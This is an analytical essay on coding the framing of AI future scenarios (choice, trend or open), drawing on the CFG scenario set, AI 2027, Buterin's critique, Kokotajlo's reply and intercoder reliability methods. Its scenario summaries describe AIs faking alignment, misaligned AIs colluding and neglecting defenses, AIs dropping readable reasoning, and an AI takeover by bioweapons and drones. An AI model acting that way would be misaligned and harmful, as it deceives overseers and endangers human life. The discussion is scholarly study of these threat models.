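- **Choice:** someone identifiable has at least two options, and the outcome depends on which one they take.
- **Trend:** one outcome follows from a force already at work. This includes passages in which people make decisions, if anyone in their position would have made the same ones.
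- **Open:** at least two alternative outcomes remain, they differ in something that no character decides, and the author doesn't treat either as the expected one.
- **Uncoded:** the passage describes life in the future but gives no hint of what brought it about.

The grammar is only a clue. "Companies cut their staff" has an actor as its subject, but if the next sentence explains that their rivals had already done so, the passage describes a trend. Probabilities matter mainly when there are several outcomes. An author who describes three futures and gives one a 90 percent chance hasn't written an open set. The question about policy is a check. If a coder has chosen "choice" but can't name anyone whom a policy could persuade or restrain, the passage needs rereading.

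### How the Centre for Future Generations built its set

*Advanced AI: Possible Futures* is a good test because it mixes framings. The Centre for Future Generations built it with morphological analysis, the technique behind the British scenarios. The team listed 25 factors, kept nine that it considered important for policy and reasonably independent of one another, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. Two of the questions are whether a single developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced AI. The nine questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers.

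The team then looked for pairs and triplets of answers to exclude. It ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, because it thought governments would probably not make AI a security priority without the rapid gains from such automation. This exclusion removed a quarter of the 512 combinations. The team also left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered these plausible but less useful for planning. It sorted the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and revised them with comments from 20 outside experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project.

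CFG presents the five published scenarios, each with two endings, using only two main variables. The first is whether automated research makes progress fast or progress levels off. The second is whether one developer dominates or several compete.

Some of the nine questions concern decisions. For example, governments choose whether to sign a treaty, but the method treats the treaty as a condition, either present or absent, just like the existence of a reliable alignment technique. This makes the whole set look more open than some of the stories in it.

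### Four passages

The passages below, in summary, come from the scenarios by Özcan and colleagues.

Take-off opens in 2025, with the leading AI companies starting to use AI agents to automate their own research. They reason that their competitors will do it if they don't, and that whoever succeeds will quickly pull ahead.

Near the end of the main Plateau storyline, in early 2027, the leading company, FrontierAI, starts a training run with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. Its managers bet that scale and a new training method will finally make AI agents reliable. If the run fails, they will concentrate on selling products based on existing models.

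In Diplomacy, a safety-minded company asks the American and Chinese governments in early 2029 to ban models above a certain capability level. The American president's advisers are split over whether AI or China is the greater threat. The two presidents talk over a hotline and agree that research may continue but companies may not release more capable models to the public.

In Unstable Pause, one of the two endings of Diplomacy, FrontierAI's chief executive asks a new American president in 2031 to relax that agreement. After weeks of consultation, the president allows a twelve-month pilot in secure government facilities. China does the same within days. The passage ends, "Caution has yielded—once again—to great-power competition."

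| Question | Take-off, 2025 | Plateau, 2027 | Diplomacy, 2029 | Unstable Pause, 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch point and decider | None | A branch point, but nobody decides whether the run works | The two presidents | The American president |
| Subject of the decisive verb | Companies, pushed by competition | The training run | The two presidents | The president, then "caution" |
| End states remaining | One | Two | One, after the presidents reject a full ban | One |
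| Probabilities | None | None | None | None |
| What policy could change | The rewards for racing | How well people prepare | The presidents' decision | The decision or the rivalry |
| Code | Trend | Open | Choice | Choice or trend |

The Plateau passage contains a decision, because FrontierAI's managers could have saved their money. But both endings begin after the managers have invested it, and the endings differ in whether the investment pays off. A coder who looked only for people making decisions would miscode this passage.

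The passage from Unstable Pause is harder to code. The president understands the danger, takes weeks to decide and could presumably refuse, which suggests a choice. But the last sentence attributes the decision to a rivalry that has produced the same result before, which suggests that another president would have done the same. The codebook needs an extra rule, such as "If the narrator explains a decision by a general force, code it as a trend." Under that rule, the passage counts as a trend. The opposite rule would also be defensible, but both coders have to use the same one.

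### What separates the endings

The endings of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios mostly don't depend on decisions, even though the Centre describes the scenarios as highlighting critical decision points.

| Scenario | Endings | What separates them | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem | Whether a large training run works | Open |
| Big AI | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail | No marked branch point | Trend or open |
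| Diplomacy | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause | Whether alignment research succeeds | Open |
| Arms Race | Hot War; Multipolar World | Whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it | Choice |
| Take-off | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control | Whether the AIs were aligned all along | Open |

Arms Race is the only scenario whose endings clearly differ because of a decision. In July 2028 the Chinese president proposes a pause in military AI, and the United States refuses because it has no reliable way to check compliance. A month later, Chinese troops land in Taiwan in one ending, and Chinese ships surround the island in the other. Even so, the scenario never shows the president weighing the two options. The team initially assumed that the race would lead to acute conflict, and added the more restrained ending after experts pointed out that governments might act more cautiously.

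In Diplomacy, the policy of banning new model releases can't explain why the endings differ. The ban keeps researchers outside the United States from studying the systems they are trying to make safe, and their work suffers in Unstable Pause. But the same ban is in force at the start of Licensed Utopia, where the research succeeds. A possible cause is that most of the leading AIs in Unstable Pause have stopped reasoning in text that people can read. If Özcan and colleagues had shown a company deciding to accept this in return for better performance, the endings would depend on a choice.

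The two endings of Big AI may not be alternatives, since both could happen in the same world. By mid-2027, three American companies control about 85 percent of the market for advanced AI. One ending then follows workers who lose their jobs, and the other follows governments that drop regulations when the companies threaten to withdraw their services. A coder could reasonably treat the endings as two views of a single trend.

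Take-off resembles *AI 2027* in its events but not in its framing. In both stories, a few employees suspect that the AI is only pretending to be aligned, and a whistleblower goes public. In *AI 2027*, this leads to the committee's vote. In Take-off, managers dismiss the employees' concerns, a smear campaign targets the whistleblower, and development continues as before. By the time the endings separate in 2030, it is already settled whether the AIs share human goals well enough, but nobody in the story knows the answer.

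### The unit of analysis

The results depend on whether the coder examines the whole set, one scenario or one passage. The whole set is open because it contains several futures, and the Centre for Future Generations considered giving them likelihoods but decided not to. When the coder judges the scenarios by what separates their endings, three are open, one is a choice and one is doubtful. But most of the text before the endings reads as a trend.

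The framing of Take-off differs widely between these levels. The set presents it as one of five possibilities, and its endings depend on an unknown fact. Within the story, though, competition drives nearly every step. Companies automate research because their rivals will, a Chinese developer releases powerful models for fear of American dominance, and businesses adopt AI because adopters are overtaking them. Even the numbers accompanying the set are extrapolations. The team assumed that the computing power of the largest training run would initially grow by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 in Take-off, with growth slowing over time.

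A researcher who counted passages might therefore call the document a collection of trends, but would call it open after coding the scenarios as a set. Counting passages also gives more weight to long scenarios such as Take-off, which has seven dated periods before its endings, while Plateau and Big AI have two each. One remedy is to calculate the shares of choice, trend and open passages within each scenario and then average them across scenarios, so that every scenario counts equally.

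The boundaries of a passage can change its code too. Without its last sentence, the Unstable Pause passage would be coded as a choice. Krippendorff (2004), in *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data*, treats finding the units in continuous text as a separate problem from interpreting them. The simplest solution is to divide the text before anyone codes it, for example by paragraph or by dated period.

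Material that accompanies the scenarios should be a separate unit. In its analysis of the scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations writes that major social change is no longer a question of "if", which is a trend framing. It also calls the range of possible futures extraordinarily wide, which is an open framing. Its conclusion that today's decisions will shape the future stays uncoded under the codebook. The conclusion sounds like a choice framing but doesn't specify a decider or a pair of options.

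### Measuring agreement between coders

To find out whether a codebook works, two people apply it to the same passages without consulting each other. Suppose they code 100 passages, with these invented results:

| | B: choice | B: trend | B: open | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: choice | 26 | 3 | 1 | 30 |
| A: trend | 7 | 39 | 4 | 50 |
| A: open | 2 | 3 | 15 | 20 |
| Total for B | 35 | 45 | 20 | 100 |

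They agree on 26 + 39 + 15 = 80 passages. Some of this agreement could be luck. If both had assigned their codes at random, in the same proportions as in the table, they would have agreed on a share of

0.30 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.37.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement:

κ = (0.80 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) ≈ 0.68.

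A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Half of the 20 disagreements in the table are between choice and trend, so the codebook most needs a better rule for passages like the one from Unstable Pause.

Standards differ on whether 0.68 is good enough. A widely used scale by Landis and Koch calls anything from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial", though they described their cut-offs as completely arbitrary, according to *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, a study of a questionnaire for child-care centers. Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in content analysis, set stricter thresholds for his own measure, alpha. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) lists them: results of 0.80 or more are reliable, those from 0.67 to 0.79 are tentative, and anything lower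 is unreliable. By that standard, 0.68 is just inside the tentative range, and two more disagreements between the two coders would probably put it below.

Kappa can also be low when coders agree on most passages. Suppose each coder calls 90 of 100 passages trends and 10 choices, and they agree on 85 of the trends and 5 of the choices. Their agreement is 90 percent, but chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is only 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44. This could easily happen with Take-off, in which most passages are trends. The low kappa is justified, because the coders agreed on only 5 of the 15 passages that at least one of them called choices.

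Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, builds alpha from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

In the example with 80 agreements, the observed disagreement is 0.20 and the expected disagreement is about 0.63, so alpha is also about 0.68. Alpha is useful because it works for more than two coders and for incomplete data, such as when a third person has coded only half of the passages. It can also treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones, which would suit the question about how many end states remain, where 2 and 3 are closer than 1 and 5.

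Better rules can raise agreement considerably. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, rewrote one codebook for political texts, adding clearer definitions and instructions for mixed cases. Agreement among three human coders rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. The coders were working on the same texts for the second time, so familiarity may have helped a little. A team that revises the framing codebook should test it on new passages.

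### Language models as coders

A language model can apply a codebook to far more passages than a person has time to read. To compare models' codes with people's, Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 models and three people the same instructions for tasks from 14 political science studies. The models and people coded 100 texts for each study, marking whether one concept, such as taxes or moral rhetoric, was present. On the seven tasks where people agreed best, average alpha was 0.61 among people and between 0.47 and 0.64 between each model and people, excluding the oldest model. On the seven harder tasks, alpha was only 0.28 among people and 0.29 to 0.44 between these same models and people.

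The models therefore did about as well as the people, who sometimes did not do very well. The three people, who also wrote the study, had neither trained together nor discussed difficult cases, so an experienced team would probably set a higher standard. Agreement among the three ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02, slightly worse than chance, for emotive rhetoric. Framing may be closer to emotive rhetoric in difficulty, since a single word rarely reveals it.

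People and models tended to disagree about the same texts. In the seven clearer tasks, the models matched a third person's code about 89 percent of the time when two other people agreed on a text, and 66 percent of the time when those two disagreed. Much of the disagreement thus seems to come from unclear texts or rules rather than from mistakes that only models make. Disagreement between models can therefore show researchers which passages to reread.

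In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) questioned whether matching people is the right goal. Three trained people and five models applied 72 codes to messages that teachers had sent to an AI service. A message could have several codes, so the team measured agreement by dividing the number of codes that two coders shared by the number that either had used. Agreement averaged 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models, a gap that would normally suggest the models had coded less well.

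An education researcher then compared pairs of codings without knowing who had produced them. In the 515 comparisons between a person and a model where the researcher had a preference, the person's coding won 51.5 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The choice of model mattered more, with Claude Opus 4.8 winning 58.8 percent of its comparisons with people and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 winning 37.3 percent. There was only one judge, and another expert might have preferred the people's codings more often.

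The results for individual codes are more useful for coding scenarios. The human coders agreed fairly well about which messages involved planning an entire lesson, but in disputed cases the judge supported the models' use of this code more often than the humans'. Two scenario coders could likewise both be wrong in agreeing that every passage with a president in it is a choice. The models did badly where a code depended on a purpose that the teacher hadn't stated, such as adapting support to students at different levels. The judge supported 86 percent of the disputed uses of that code by people and 27 percent of those by models. A scenario coder also has to infer whether the president in Unstable Pause could have refused.

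Another problem with coding AI scenarios is that a model's training data may include reviews of *AI 2027* that mention its two endings, so the model's codes may reflect those reviews rather than the passage being coded. Researchers could check for this by changing the names and dates in a sample of passages and seeing whether the codes change.

Some passages will remain ambiguous even with good rules. Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting a range that covers every possible way of coding them. Suppose that several models and a human reader have coded 100 passages, that 15 remain ambiguous, and that 20 of the other 85 are choices. The share of choices is then between 20 percent, if none of the ambiguous passages is a choice, and 35 percent, if all of them are. If another scenario set has a range of 30 to 40 percent, the ranges overlap, so the coding can't show which set presents the future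 as a choice more often.

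## What differences in framing reveal about assumptions

When two coders agree that the ending of *AI 2027* depends on a choice, they have learned something about the document. Many readers also draw conclusions about its authors, for example that they expect a small committee to save or doom humanity. Oldenburg and Papyshev drew a similar inference when they read determinism into three manifestos. Such inferences are often reasonable, but they can go wrong in several ways.

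### From framing to belief

The argument has three steps:

- Authors choose how to frame the future.
- The framing they choose fits some beliefs better than others.
- Their framing is therefore evidence that they hold those beliefs.

The strength of the evidence depends on how often people with the belief would use the framing, compared with people without it. As an invented example, suppose that 60 percent of authors who consider AI progress unpredictable would write an open set of scenarios, and that 20 percent of those who consider it predictable would do the same. An analyst who begins undecided, at 50 percent, and then sees an open set should put the chance that its authors consider progress unpredictable at

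0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75 percent.

Now suppose that clients insist on an open set in 80 percent of cases and leave the authors free in the rest. Of the authors who consider progress unpredictable, 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92 percent now write open sets. So do 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 84 percent of the others. The analyst's estimate should rise only from 50 percent to

0.92 / (0.92 + 0.84) ≈ 52 percent.

Nobody has measured the real percentages for AI scenarios, so an analyst can't use this calculation to decide how confident to be. But it does show why it is useful to ask whether a scenario's writers would have framed the future in the same way if they had believed the opposite.

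### Commission, audience and genre

The scenarios from the Government Office for Science leave out British policy by design, so their framing is probably a poor guide to what the office assumes. A coder who recorded which characters have power would find a British government that does almost nothing until 2030, and might conclude that the office considers Britain helpless. But the office wants the scenarios to help officials develop policy that is resilient to different futures, which would have little point if policy made no difference.

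The intended audience also influences what authors include. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that the team behind *AI 2040* took a passage about auctioning off galaxies out of the main text because they feared policymakers in Washington would find it too weird. The material is still in an epilogue and a supplement. Someone also warned him not to call the citizens' dividend a universal basic income. Neither decision changed what the team believes, but someone who reads only the main text would underestimate how strange they expect the future to be.

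Genre matters because a story needs a date for each event and an ending. In *AI 2040*, the intelligence explosion begins soon after people give aligned AIs the final say over nuclear weapons. Alexander explains that this timing is just for narrative flow. He thinks that if the AIs wanted to wait until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, people should let them. An analyst who read the date in the title as the authors' view of how long caution should last could be wrong by 60 years.

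These explanations weaken framing as evidence of what authors think, but it is still some evidence, because authors also choose their commissions and genres. A consultant who was certain of one outcome might turn down a job that involved writing five scenarios. Civil servants have less freedom to refuse, so their framing is weaker evidence of their views.

### Four assumptions to look for

Assumptions about four questions matter especially for AI policy: how predictable progress is, who can influence it, whether one leader can dominate everyone else, and whether people can reverse their mistakes. A scenario's framing can suggest what its writers assume about each, but they could always have chosen that framing for another reason.

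| Assumption | Framing that fits it | Another reason to use that framing |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is predictable | Trend | The available data form a series that is easy to extend |
| A few people can change the outcome | Choice | The authors want to persuade those people |
| One leader can dominate everyone else | Choice with a single decider | Readers can follow one protagonist more easily than twenty |
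| Mistakes are permanent | Choice with a single branch point | A later correction would make the decision less dramatic |

Assumptions about dominance and reversibility are easy to miss because a story can depend on them without mentioning them. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee's vote decides the fate of humanity only if OpenBrain is so far ahead that no other organization's decisions matter as much, and if nobody can later repair the damage from a bad vote. The characters argue about whether to slow down, so readers may accept both assumptions without noticing.

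However, different framings can share the same assumption. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues frame the future as a trend, with no dominant leader, but they also expect the loss of human influence to become practically irreversible.

### The missing defenses in *AI 2027*

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shows how to find a hidden assumption. He concentrates on how everyone dies in AI 2027's race ending, setting aside his own expectation of slower progress and leaving open whether superintelligence is dangerous by default. In that ending, the AI Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030, lets them spread silently, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the survivors.

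He asks what everyone else must have failed to do for this attack to succeed. They must not have cleaned the air in their buildings, noticed an unknown virus spreading, or found ways to strengthen people's immune systems, although researchers are working on all of these today. As a rough guess, he suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together that makes

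4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

An epidemic grows only if each case causes more than one new case. In a population without immunity, a case of measles causes about 15. Dividing that by 18 gives less than one, so even measles would die out. These factors are guesses, and an AI might design something more contagious than measles. But Consensus-1 needs nearly everyone to be infected before anyone notices.

Buterin compares the missing defenses with the technology that the scenario does include. In the race ending, its infographic shows cures for cancer and aging, and even mind uploading, by 2029. By 2030 the leading AI is covering prairies and icecaps with factories. He argues that the second-best AI in such a world could surely install some sensors, lamps and filters. He concludes that *AI 2027* implicitly lets the leading AI gain godlike powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly where they are.

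He applies the same reasoning to hacking and persuasion. An AI that is brilliant at finding bugs helps attackers at first, but once developers have it too, they can find the bugs before releasing their software. If 100 million superintelligent copies can't produce secure code for the systems that keep people alive, he says, then superintelligence is less powerful than the scenario depicts. Against a superhuman persuader, people could use a slightly weaker AI that works for them and points out the persuader's tricks.

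Buterin says these defenses work only if some police and armed forces are independent of Consensus-1, it can't hack all of them at once, and it hasn't persuaded everyone that defenses are unnecessary. His biological measures also don't stop mosquito-sized drones. He thinks a good chance of failing even partially could deter an AI that already has a comfortable position, though he doesn't predict an easy victory for people.

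The assumption affects policy. If a leader can always crush everyone else, the only hope is to make sure the leader is benevolent. Buterin thinks people can influence how easily a leader could crush the others, and he worries that helping one "aligned" project win would leave no defense if that project later proved misaligned. He still wants to slow AI down, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

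### Who would build the defenses?

In his point-by-point reply, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) denied that there was a contradiction. In his version of the story, the leading AIs and their companies spend 2028 absorbing their competitors, partnering with them or driving them out of business. Nearly all the inventions of 2029 therefore come from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs, which are misaligned and working together. These AIs can cure cancer and still neglect any defense that would get in their way. People can't have loyal AI advisers either, because in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal.

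Kokotajlo admitted that the scenario's race ending doesn't really describe this consolidation. Buterin had found a real gap in the story but filled it by wrongly inferring that defensive technology would not advance. Kokotajlo had instead assumed that no capable company would be left to use it against the leaders. Both assumptions lead to the same published story, so even a very careful reader could not have told which one Kokotajlo had in mind.

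The dispute then moved to how large a lead has to be to matter. Kokotajlo fears that defenders with an aligned AI would lose if they were six months behind. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the best AI, but he expects that aligning an AI would set a company back by more than that. Tom Davidson, a researcher who joined the discussion, replied that six months might not matter much, because a takeover would also require factories and other infrastructure that would take years to build.

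Davidson also doubted that the AIs could neglect defensive research without anyone noticing. If OpenBrain's employees asked their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and asked human experts for a separate list, a great idea that appeared only on the experts' list would give the employees reason for suspicion. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could list ten reforms to stop OpenAI from gaining too much power, and OpenAI probably wouldn't be carrying out any of them, but there would be no consensus that this proved bad intentions. Another participant objected that a company's staff has far more control over its AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that a company united in distrust of its AI would be in a different position from the one he had imagined, in which managers trusted it.

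Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that longer timelines help defenders and that relying on a single dominant AI is worrying. He also expects real events to be messier than the attack in *AI 2027*, and said the team had been under pressure to keep the story simple and short. Because the clean ending is partly a product of the genre, it is good evidence that he expects people to lose to a misaligned superintelligence that their leaders trust, but poor evidence that he expects this to happen within an afternoon. He also regretted the title, since a colleague had suggested *AI 2028*.

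Finally, he challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario of about five pages, including how the misaligned AIs fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the defensive tools, because nobody has the technical ability until 2028 and by then OpenBrain's AI may be undermining them. The exercise would test Buterin's own assumption that at least one highly capable AI will be on people's side.

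### Dominance, extinction or replacement

Some researchers start with assumptions rather than framing. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts experts' public statements into three doctrines. The four researchers work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture.

| Doctrine | Expected pace | Who controls the most advanced AI | Can one leader dominate? | Can people reverse the outcome? |
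|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Superintelligence within years | Whoever builds it first | Yes | Probably not, because the lead keeps growing |
| Extinction | Superintelligence, probably soon | Nobody | Yes, but the leader is an AI | No |
| Replacement | Usually slower | People and existing institutions | No | The existing order largely survives |

The dominance and extinction doctrines differ mainly on whether the builders can keep control of their AI, and that assumption is enough to turn a reason for winning the race into a reason for stopping it. Amadori and colleagues warn that a country that believes in dominance might take extreme measures against a rival's AI program, while a country that expects replacement would see those measures as unnecessary and provocative.

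A scenario's framing is a poor guide to its doctrine. The race ending of *AI 2027* follows from a vote and *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a drift, but both belong to the extinction doctrine, which covers sudden takeovers as well as gradual handovers of control. A single document can also contain two doctrines. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is closer to the dominance doctrine, because an American project keeps control of superintelligence and becomes the dominant power in the world.

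Amadori and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, under all three doctrines. He has argued that democracies should stay ahead in AI, has put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and has written an essay in which AI cures most diseases without overturning the political order. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between doctrines. Their scheme probably works better for sorting statements than people, because the same person may emphasize different things in an essay about medicine and an essay about export controls.

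### What risk papers leave out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for unstated assumptions in academic papers on existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and found 233 records, of which 81 remained after they removed duplicates and papers that didn't fit. At least two of the three researchers read each paper and used a coding sheet to record how it defined AI and risk, how it dealt with time and probability, and which economic, political and material conditions it discussed.

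Many of the papers measured AI against people, and a good number linked losing control of AI to it becoming conscious or gaining a similar mental state. Papers often estimated dates and probabilities, but almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. One exception questioned whether AI could keep improving ever faster as chipmaking reaches physical limits.

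Bareis and colleagues turned their findings into a list of questions for readers. Does the author expect growth in AI's abilities to be linear, exponential or dependent on circumstances? Does the text mention who owns the AI, or what infrastructure it needs? Does the author have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI? An analyst could usefully ask these questions about a scenario.

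A paper's omissions are weak evidence of what its authors believe, though. A philosopher writing about whether machines can suffer may ignore the supply of chips because it is irrelevant to the question. The finding also doesn't apply to *AI 2027*, which came out six months after the search and discusses computing power, espionage and politics at length. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases don't cover every view in the field.

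The review itself calls for less attention to the worst possible outcomes and more to how AI is built and used now. It concludes that existential-risk futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritize. The evidence doesn't establish this, because an assumption can be true even if an author fails to defend it. The argument also depends on attention to distant dangers taking attention away from present ones, an assumption the reviewers state openly but don't test.

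### Do scenarios share their authors' values?

The most direct test of a link between who designs scenarios and what values they contain comes from environmental research. *Value archetypes in future scenarios* (Harmáčková, Eisenack and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 257 scenarios from peer-reviewed studies about nature and human well-being. Coders recorded which of ten kinds of value each scenario contained, such as valuing nature for itself or as a source of profit, and who had helped design it, such as governments, businesses, local communities and academics. An algorithm then found five recurring combinations of values.

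To see whether certain values went with certain designers, the team calculated a measure called lift:

lift = share of scenarios with both features / (share with the first × share with the second).

A lift of 1 means two features occur together as often as they would by chance. In an invented example, communities helped design 40 percent of 200 scenarios, and 25 percent of the 200 value nature for its own sake. We would expect 0.40 × 0.25 × 200 = 20 scenarios to have both features by chance. If 30 do, the lift is 30 / 20 = 1.5.

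Academics and other experts less often than expected helped design scenarios that value nature for itself and for its benefits to society, while governments and communities did so more often. But designers and values did not match one to one. Harmáčková and colleagues point out that a single group usually writes several scenarios with different values, so a scenario's values can't simply be those of its designers. The same is true of AI scenarios. CFG's set ranges from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, and its authors can't expect both outcomes.

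Even the associations the study found may have other causes, such as the size of the area covered. Scenarios about small areas presented nature as valuable in itself more often than scenarios about large ones, and communities may be more likely to take part in local projects. Scenarios from the same project also share designers, so the 257 scenarios are not fully independent evidence. The study still improves on guessing authors' values from a text, because it recorded designers and content separately. Nobody appears to have done the same for AI scenarios, although many name their authors, funders and reviewers.

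### One team, two framings

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040: Plan A* differ in framing but share most of the beliefs behind them, because the AI Futures Project produced both. In October 2025 the organization called *AI 2027* a descriptive forecast and announced that its next big project would be prescriptive.

| | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Forecast | Recommendation |
| Framing | Mostly trend, then one vote | Choice by two governments |
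| If nobody slows down | Superintelligence within a few years | Superintelligence in 2030 |
| Main danger of a race | Losing control to misaligned AI | Losing control to misaligned AI |
| One dominant project | Dangerous even if its AI is aligned | Dangerous, so the deal spreads AI among many companies and countries |
| Reversing a mistake | Impossible after 2027 in the race ending | Possible, because rivals can destroy each other's new datacenters |

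Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours suggests that the team did not become more confident in governments between 2025 and 2026, though the framings alone might give that impression. He said that under current conditions AIs are more likely than not to turn on people, and that he doesn't expect anyone to solve the problems in time. The team also gives its own plan low odds, and Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that America acts wisely in the story only "by narrative fiat".

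In Plan A, governments have to build reversibility by putting their datacenters within easy reach of a rival. Only people who think AI progress is normally irreversible would recommend such an awkward arrangement, so the last row of the table doesn't show a change of mind about whether people can reverse their mistakes. The wish to spread AI more widely wasn't new in 2026 either, since Kokotajlo had already agreed with Buterin in July 2025 about the danger of a single dominant AI.

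The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of authors overlap but aren't identical, and their forecasts moved later and then earlier again between the two documents. Still, the change of purpose explains the change of framing better than any change in the team's beliefs.

### Eleven things both sides believe

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* appeared in the same month and seem to describe very different futures. In the first, a committee's vote decides whether humanity survives, while in the second, businesses take decades to adopt a useful technology. In July 2025, authors from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. In November they published eleven shared beliefs in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who belonged to neither team, brought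 them together and wrote the first draft.

Both sides agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, which they define as systems that can do virtually everything people can do, equally well but faster and cheaper. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed such systems within a decade, the results would not be normal at all. They consider alignment unsolved and don't want today's AI to control nuclear weapons, datacenters or government decisions. They want independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and they think a secret intelligence explosion could be catastrophic. Someone who knew only the two framings would probably have expected them to disagree about most of this.

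The *AI 2027* team disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether AI that automates AI research can overcome obstacles outside the laboratory. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the team calls this its biggest disagreement with them and expects AI to start improving itself in a powerful loop within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think a lack of real-world data could hold back such a loop, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two positions. The opposed framings reflect a real difference in belief, but the difference is narrower than the framings suggest.

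The joint statement is also a genre, and it favors wording that everyone can sign. For example, "at least" as big a deal as the internet covers both a gradual rise in productivity and robots dismantling planets. Some of the agreement also looked less secure within a year. In Asterisk, both sides wrote that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The following July, 80,000 Hours gave the end of 2028 as Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research, a step that he expects to speed up progress dramatically. The text of *AI 2027* did not change in that time, so its framing could at best be evidence of what its authors believed when they wrote it.

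### What an analyst may infer

An analyst can infer from framing alone what a story needs in order to hold together. For example, the ending of *AI 2027* depends on a committee vote, and that vote matters so much only if OpenBrain has a lead that others can't overcome. Claiming that the authors believe a committee will decide humanity's future would require evidence from outside the story.

The evidence to look for depends on which belief an analyst wants to identify. Forecasts that authors have published under their own names, preferably with a range of dates, show how fast they expect progress to be. The odds they give to governments using their power help show how much power they think governments have. Asking how many months' lead would be decisive reveals views about dominance, as it did in Kokotajlo's exchange with Davidson. To learn whether authors think a bad decision could be reversed,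 an analyst can ask what they would do after one and whether they think anyone would still be able to do it.

A framing is stronger evidence of what its writers assume when it goes against what the client, the audience or the genre would favor. If a chipmaker commissions a story about growth and its consultants deliver five futures, two of them with collapsing demand, the consultants probably do consider demand uncertain. Similarly, many readers would have welcomed a good ending to *AI 2027* with a long slowdown, but the team failed to write a believable one. That failure is better evidence of the team's beliefs than the happy ending it did publish.
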